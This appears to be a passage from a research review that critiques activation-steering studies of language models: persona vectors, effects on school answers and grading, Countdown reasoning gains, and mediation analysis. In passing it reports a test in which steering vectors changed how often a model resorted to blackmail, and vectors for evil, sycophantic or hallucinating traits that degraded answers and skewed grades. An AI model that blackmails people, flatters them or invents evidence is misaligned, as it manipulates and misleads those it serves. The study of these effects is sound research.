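The only comparison was with the unsteered model, so the experiment doesn't show that the gains depend on the personas. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports modest gains on MMLU even from steering with random directions, although these helped on only two of its other tasks. A better test would compare the persona directions with random ones, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does for a vector meant to improve a model's confidence estimates. That vector beat most of the 20 random directions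 in some settings, but not consistently.

Researchers could test whether the personas matter by steering with random directions instead. They could test whether the timing, the new part of the method, matters by adding the same persona vectors in randomly chosen paragraphs.

### Opposite traits with the same effect

Steering towards opposite traits is another useful control, because if both directions raise a score, the named trait can't be the whole reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards high and low levels of each Big Five trait. They changed the activity of individual neurons in the feed-forward steps rather than adding a vector to the residual stream.

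All ten settings raised average scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but lowered scores on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion lowered BBH scores by 39.5 points. The trait still affected the size of the change. Across models and tests, scores were about 11 points higher with the high openness setting than with the low one. Openness may help, or the low setting may just do more general damage.

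The paper also proposes choosing personas for each question based on which ones worked on a similar question. It reports 78.7% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, compared with 54.1% for the best single option. But the method usually recommends several personas, and a question counts as solved if any of them gets it right. The comparison with a single answer is unfair because it depends on choosing in hindsight, the same problem Zheng and colleagues found with role prompts.

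### Answering school questions in character

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that appears in longer answers. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson steered models as they wrote short answers to ten school questions in science and English, from a public dataset called ASAP-SAS. They used seven traits and their opposites:

- evil and good
- apathetic and empathetic
- hallucinating and factual
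- humorous and serious
- impolite and polite
- optimistic and pessimistic
- sycophantic and candid

The researchers steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b at a layer near the middle of each model, always with a multiplier of 2 or −2. They did not rescale the vectors, so the steering strength is not comparable between models.

Each model wrote ten answers per question in each condition, and GPT-5.2 marked them using the official marking guide. With marks converted to a scale from 0 to 1, these were the results:

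| Model | Most harmful trait | Change in mark | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Humorous | −0.420 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Hallucinating | −0.063 | 0 of 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Evil | −0.443 | 7 of 14 |

The humorous vector lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 1.3 marks on a question worth three. The judge might have penalised jokes in otherwise correct answers, but the researchers also found invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning notes. The evil result for gpt-oss-20b needs more caution. Zeng and colleagues could not get evil replies from this model when the prompt contained the word "evil", and at least one of Wu and Henriksson's prompts contains it, so their vector may come from very few usable replies.

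In Qwen3-4B, all seven opposite traits also lowered the marks. Steering towards "factual" was among the most harmful, although it should help with a school question. Wu and Henriksson conclude that the vectors often disturb the model instead of giving precise control over its style. This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that steering always does some harm.

Steering lowered scores most on English questions, especially literary analysis. In Qwen3-4B, the average size of the score change was 0.261 in English and 0.070 in science. Scores on a question about how substances cross cell membranes hardly changed under any trait, probably because its marking guide accepts only a few specific answers. An essay on literature gives the model more opportunities to choose bad evidence or argue badly.

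The paper's largest ratio between the subjects, 11 to 1, is less convincing. It comes from Qwen3-32B, where the averages were 0.105 and 0.010 but none of the 14 overall effects was significant. These averages are of the size of each change in marks, regardless of direction, so random rises and falls cannot cancel out, and marks for English answers probably vary more to begin with.

### Grading in character

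Wu and Henriksson then had the steered models grade. They pooled the 4,500 answers from all three models, and each model marked the whole pool 15 times, once without steering and once for each of the 14 traits. These are the average marks without steering and the largest shifts in each direction:

| Grader | Average mark | Most lenient | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | Good, +0.029 | Impolite, −0.028 |
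| Qwen3-32B | 0.709 | Optimistic, +0.023 | Humorous, −0.030 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | Good, +0.233 | Factual, −0.101 |

In general, evil and impolite graders gave lower marks, while good and optimistic ones gave higher marks. The hallucinating version of gpt-oss-20b also gave higher marks, by 0.142, perhaps because it overlooked mistakes. The shifts in marks correlated only moderately between models, from 0.50 to 0.57. Within each model, a trait shifted marks by about the same amount for every kind of simulated student.

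English questions were again the most sensitive, with shifts 2.5 to 3 times as large as those for science questions. In Qwen3-4B, the gap between the harshest and most lenient graders was 0.338 for an essay on censorship and 0.021 for a question about the cell membrane.

Even without steering, Qwen3-4B scored the same answers 0.235 higher on average than gpt-oss-20b did, a gap as large as the biggest effect of steering. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards "good" raised its average to 0.758, almost exactly Qwen3-4B's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar spread on school essays, where average marks from different model judges varied by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by no more than 1%. Compared with that human difference, even the shifts of about 3% in the Qwen models are large.

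A change in severity doesn't show that a grader has become less accurate. If gpt-oss-20b was already too harsh, the "good" vector may have made its marks more accurate. Wu and Henriksson recommend testing each steered grader on answers that people have already marked, and their dataset includes real students' answers with human scores. This could also show whether a steered grader still ranks good answers above bad ones, which can't be determined from average marks.

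## What steering can and cannot show about reasoning quality

Steering changed the marks the graders gave, but not necessarily how well they graded. Many of the reasoning experiments are similarly inconclusive. Adding feature 30939 doubled a model's accuracy on Countdown, but drawing conclusions from this about how models reason requires further claims, each with its own evidence.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

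Readers could draw four conclusions from the Countdown result, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that adding the vector raised accuracy. The second is that conversational surprise, rather than something else in the vector, raised it. The third is that surprise helped by making the model check and revise its work. The strongest is that the model also reasons this way without steering.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Experiments that supply it |
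|---|---|---|
| Adding this vector changed the output | The same prompts with and without the vector, and a difference too large for chance | Most of them, including Countdown and the blackmail test |
| The labelled trait caused the change | Weaker effects from random vectors and other traits, and an effect on tasks unlike those used to find the vector | Partly, the "calm" and "desperate" vectors and altruism in the Dictator Game |
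| The trait works through better reasoning | A change in accuracy when researchers alter the reasoning steps, with length and format held equal | None fully; Venhoff and colleagues come closest |
| The model normally reasons this way | Activity along the direction before good steps in unsteered text, and more harm from removing it than from removing similar directions | None fully; He and colleagues removed features but did not compare them with unrelated ones |

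A claim in the table can be true even if one above it is false. For example, a vector with the wrong label might still improve a model's reasoning, and might do so in a way the model never uses without steering.

Adding a direction and removing it also test different things. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how models represent whether an answer is correct, uses three methods for this reason. Steering tests whether a direction can change the output. Searching for the smallest set of directions that carries the effect shows how many the model needs. Erasing the direction tests whether information about correctness remains elsewhere in the activations.

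### How the cases compare

Steering gives its clearest results for tone, because tone can be judged directly from the text. Claims about dispositions need more evidence. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects on blackmail, so their content clearly mattered. Big Five vectors changed a model's answers about risk but not its gambling, so they would have looked successful if the researchers had used only the questionnaire.

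The evidence on expertise is weaker. Potertì and colleagues used the test questions to choose their role vectors, so some of the vectors may not have improved accuracy at all. Most of the large gains with FOCUS seem to come from fine-tuning. ExpertSteer got better results with vectors from specialist models, which is some evidence that the specialist content matters, but this doesn't show that the steered model reasons better about medicine.

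The gain on Countdown and Phi-4-reasoning's loss are solid evidence that steering changed accuracy, and the random features tested on Countdown partly isolate the trait's effect. Venhoff and colleagues have the best evidence about the reasoning steps themselves, because their hybrid model did better with vectors for suitable steps than with vectors for randomly chosen ones. But a separate reasoning model chose the steps, so the result doesn't show how the base model reasons on its own.

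### Activations that the model never produces by itself

Steering is evidence about a model's normal reasoning only if the steered activations resemble ones that occur without steering. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how a difference-in-means vector can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

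Their toy circuit takes an activation of four numbers, computes three units from it and adds them up. A total above zero means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two possible activations:

- **Class A:** (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- **Class B:** (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B activation changes the answer to A:

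| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the first B activation, the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. Someone who saw only the output would think that v had made the circuit recognise A in its usual way.

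Grant and colleagues suggest checking the steered activation by moving it to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The total then falls to zero and the answer returns to B. But the same happens with the second B activation, where unit 1 produced the new answer, as it does for a natural A. This circuit gives a total of zero even for the average of the two A activations. The check can therefore remove an ordinary effect along with an artificial one.

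In real models, Grant and colleagues found that difference-in-means edits, SAE reconstructions and a third common method all moved activations measurably away from their natural range. They consider such a shift harmless for most purposes if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. But a shift that seems harmless with one prompt can change the answer with another, so they recommend reporting how far the activations moved and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

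This problem is especially serious in the Countdown experiment. Feature 30939 was active on about one token in 6,000 of ordinary text, but Kim and colleagues added its direction at every token. A model that reasons well with a surprise feature constantly active may not reason that way normally. Researchers could add the direction only occasionally, at strengths within the feature's usual range, and see how much of the gain remained.

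Researchers could also change the path that steering takes. If natural activations lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them can leave that surface, just as a straight line between two points on a circle cuts through the inside. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the surface instead. To use it for conversational surprise, researchers would first have to map the surface for that concept.

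### Other reasons for a change in accuracy

A vector can raise accuracy just by making a model state its answer clearly or write more. He and colleagues' feature, for example, raised Llama's accuracy by getting it to show its working. When researchers try hundreds of vectors and report the best, the gain can also come from luck. This selection probably inflated the results for role vectors.

A vector can also represent more than its label suggests. For example, the evil vector may represent role-play in general. The names of SAE features are no more reliable, since Ma and colleagues activated many supposed reasoning features by inserting a few words into ordinary text. Comparing several vectors for the same trait can help, but only if the vectors differ enough.

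Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of length one to their steering vectors. On average, the altered vectors changed trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations relative to the originals. They take this as evidence that many different vectors have the same effect. But if the original vector has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns it by less than six degrees, so one would expect little change. Random vectors as long as the original would make a fairer test.

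Even a real gain in accuracy may not mean better reasoning. In Countdown, a model can reach the target by using a number it was not given. A model can also write sensible steps without basing its answer on them. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests for this by having models write an intermediate structure before answering, then editing the structure to see whether the answer changes to match. On TabFact, which tests whether models can check statements against tables, writing the structure raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.49, but the score for how reliably answers followed the edits was only about 0.22.

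Researchers could run the same test on steered traces by changing a number in an intermediate result, letting the model continue, and checking whether it used the new number, noticed the error or gave the same answer as before. If the answer rarely depended on the written steps, a higher count of checks in the trace would be weak evidence of better reasoning.

### Why randomising the steering does not randomise the reasoning

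Kim and colleagues tried to trace the path from steering to accuracy with a set of linked regressions, which attributed about 22% of the gain to verification and other strategies. Statisticians call a variable on such a path a mediator. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the indirect effect through a mediator as:

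indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

For Countdown, Y is whether the answer is correct and the first 1 means that steering is on. M(1) is the number of checks that the model makes with steering, and M(0) is the number without it. The last term therefore describes a run that never happens, in which the model is steered but checks its work only as often as it would have without steering. Researchers have to estimate it from other runs, and Imai and colleagues prove that this works if two conditions hold:

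- Whether a run is steered has nothing to do with other causes of checking or accuracy.
- Among runs with the same steering, the number of checks has nothing to do with other causes of accuracy.

Both conditions can allow for known differences from before the steering, such as the difficulty of a problem. Kim and colleagues ran the same problems with and without steering, which satisfies the first condition. This doesn't guarantee the second, because they didn't control how often the model checked its work.

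Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the reports changed tolerance of the rally by changing how much students valued public order. But they could not randomly assign how much each student valued public order. A student's political ideology might affect both concern for public order and sympathy for the Klan, so the two could be related even if neither affected the other.

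The same thing can happen with Countdown. Suppose that steering raises accuracy by 20 points for some reason unrelated to checking, such as a better opening. It also adds two checks to each trace, but these have no effect on the answer. Puzzles with small numbers are easier to solve, and the model checks its work more often on them. If half of the puzzles have small numbers, the results might be:

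| Puzzle | Steering | Checks per trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Off | 1 | 25% |
| Small numbers | Off | 3 | 35% |
| Large numbers | On | 3 | 45% |
| Small numbers | On | 5 | 55% |

Suppose the researchers omit the size of the numbers from their regression. Whether steering is on or off, two extra checks are associated with 10 more points of accuracy, so the estimated effect of each check is 5 points. Since steering adds two checks, the estimated indirect effect is 2 × 5 = 10 points, half of the total gain. The true indirect effect is zero, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

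Comparing each puzzle only with itself would expose the problem in this example. Checks and accuracy would then rise by the same amount for every puzzle, so we could not separate the effect of checking from that of steering. This comparison would not deal with a hidden cause that arises during the run, such as the trace's coherence. Steering can affect coherence, and Imai and colleagues point out that measuring a cause of this kind is not enough without further assumptions. For hidden causes that exist before the treatment, they propose a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong such a cause must be to overturn the result.

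Changing the mediator directly would provide better evidence. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) lists several tests for an internal signal that might carry a model's reasoning. The signal should predict the outcome before the decisive text appears. Removing it should hurt performance more than a comparable edit elsewhere, and copying it from a successful run into a failing one should help more than copying something random.

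Researchers could run a similar test on the checks in a Countdown trace by deleting each one as soon as the steered model writes it, then letting the model continue. For comparison, they would delete passages of the same length that contain no checks. If accuracy fell more when they deleted the checks, that would be good evidence that checking contributes to the gain.

### Steering as a shift in prior belief

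In the theory that Bigelow and colleagues propose, steering shifts a model's prior odds for a concept such as a persona, and examples in the prompt add evidence. Their full formula for the log-odds makes numerical predictions:

log-odds = a·s + b + γN^(1−α)

Here s is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and a is how far each unit of steering shifts them. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up. If α is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

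The formula predicts that the probability of the behaviour will follow an S-shaped curve as steering increases. It also predicts how many examples the model needs before the behaviour becomes more likely than not. This happens when the log-odds reach zero, so for a concept that starts out unlikely:

N* = (−(a·s + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that a = 2, b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The evidence term is then the square root of N, and the formula gives:

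| Steering strength | Examples needed (N*) | Probability with nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49 | 2% |
| 0 | 25 | 12% |
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted values of N* correlated at 0.97 with the observed values. The formula also predicted behaviour well in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and in a task without personas, where the model had to learn from examples that the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news had been switched. But steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini in some tests, and at very high strengths the persona answers fell to chance level.

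The S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence about beliefs, because with two possible answers, anything that shifts the difference between their scores by a steady amount will produce the same curve. More interestingly, a given amount of steering shifts the log-odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. A change in the prior would have this effect, but so would a simpler mechanism in which the vector adds a fixed amount to the score of the persona's answer.

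Bigelow and colleagues did not test reasoning, but their theory suggests one explanation of the Countdown result. The model may have learned both a short style of solution and a long, exploratory one, and steering may change the odds of using each. If the log-odds of the long style start at −2, a probability of 12%, adding 3 raises the probability to 73%, while subtracting 3 lowers it to under 1%. Steering equally in opposite directions would then change the probability by very different amounts, much as steering to +10 raised accuracy far more than steering to −10 lowered it. The changes in verification also fit this pattern, but those in conflict and backtracking do not.

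If this is right, steering gives the model no new ability to reason and only makes it more likely to use a style it has already learned. To test this, researchers could vary the number of exploratory solutions in the Countdown prompt and measure how often the model adopts that style at each steering strength. If the examples and steering combined as the theory's formula predicts, that would be good evidence that both work by changing how likely the model is to use each style. Comparing steered and unsteered traces that both use the long style would show whether the vector has any other effect.

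### Training on dialogues and monologues

Kim and colleagues' training experiments avoid several of the problems with steering because they change the text that a model learns from and leave its activations alone. They don't depend on the label of an SAE feature either. The researchers used two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and prepared them in two ways:

1. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote dialogues in which two, three or four characters solve a Countdown puzzle together. The researchers kept 600 that reached a correct answer, using 500 for training and the rest for validation.
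2. For the same 600 puzzles, they also collected correct solutions written in a single voice.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of each base model on the dialogues and another on the monologues.
4. All the copies then practised Countdown with reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Accuracy made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%, with no reward for conversation.

Every ten steps, the researchers tested the models on 1,024 other puzzles. The dialogue-tuned models were ahead at each step for which the paper gives figures:

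| Model | Training step | Monologue-tuned | Dialogue-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 18% | 40% |

The ten-point difference in Qwen has a standard error of about two points with 1,024 puzzles, so the choice of puzzles can't explain it. Differences between training runs might explain it, because reinforcement learning can progress at different speeds from the same starting point. Finding a lead in two model families makes this explanation less likely, though several runs of each version would be more convincing.

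*a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a commentary on the work, adds that Qwen without any fine-tuning reached only 6% by step 40. Monologues therefore account for 22 points of the improvement over that model, and dialogues add another 10. Most of the early benefit came from fine-tuning on worked solutions in either format, and the dialogue format added a smaller but still substantial benefit.

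It is less clear whether dialogues improve final performance. Kim and colleagues write in their main text that the dialogue-tuned models reached a higher final accuracy, but in a figure caption they write that the two versions eventually converged. According to the commentary, the Qwen models ended up almost equal and the Llama models did not. Dialogue therefore seems to have made Qwen learn faster without raising its final accuracy. The Llama models might also have converged with more training.

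According to the commentary, these experiments are the strongest evidence in the paper, partly because the two sets of solutions differ only in format. But in the paper's examples, only the dialogue includes a mistake. One character multiplies 5 by 4, another points out that they need 32, not 20, and someone offers to recalculate. The monologue goes straight to the right answer and then verifies it. If these examples are typical, the dialogue-tuned models saw many more examples of noticing and correcting mistakes, which would be useful practice for Countdown in either format.

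A third set of solutions could separate the two explanations by keeping the false starts, corrections and length of the dialogues, but using a single voice and leaving out the character descriptions. If models trained on it learned as fast as the dialogue-tuned ones, the corrections would matter more than the conversation. If they learned more slowly, there would be much better evidence that the exchange between speakers helps.

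The researchers also tested whether the benefit carries over to a different task. A model fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues was quicker to learn to identify false political headlines than a model without fine-tuning. This transfer is surprising because the tasks are so different. But the comparison did not include a monologue-tuned model, so practice at writing any kind of reasoning before an answer might have helped as much.

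Qwen also became more conversational without training on any dialogues. When reinforcement learning rewarded the untuned model mainly for correct answers, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflicts of perspective became more common. This suggests that conversational habits are part of how such models normally come to solve these puzzles. They may still be a by-product, because verification also increased and could explain the gain. Perspective shifts became less common again after about step 160, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the model finding answers with fewer changes of approach. Repeating the training with a small penalty for conversational phrases, but none for checking or changing course, would show whether the model needs those phrases to learn.
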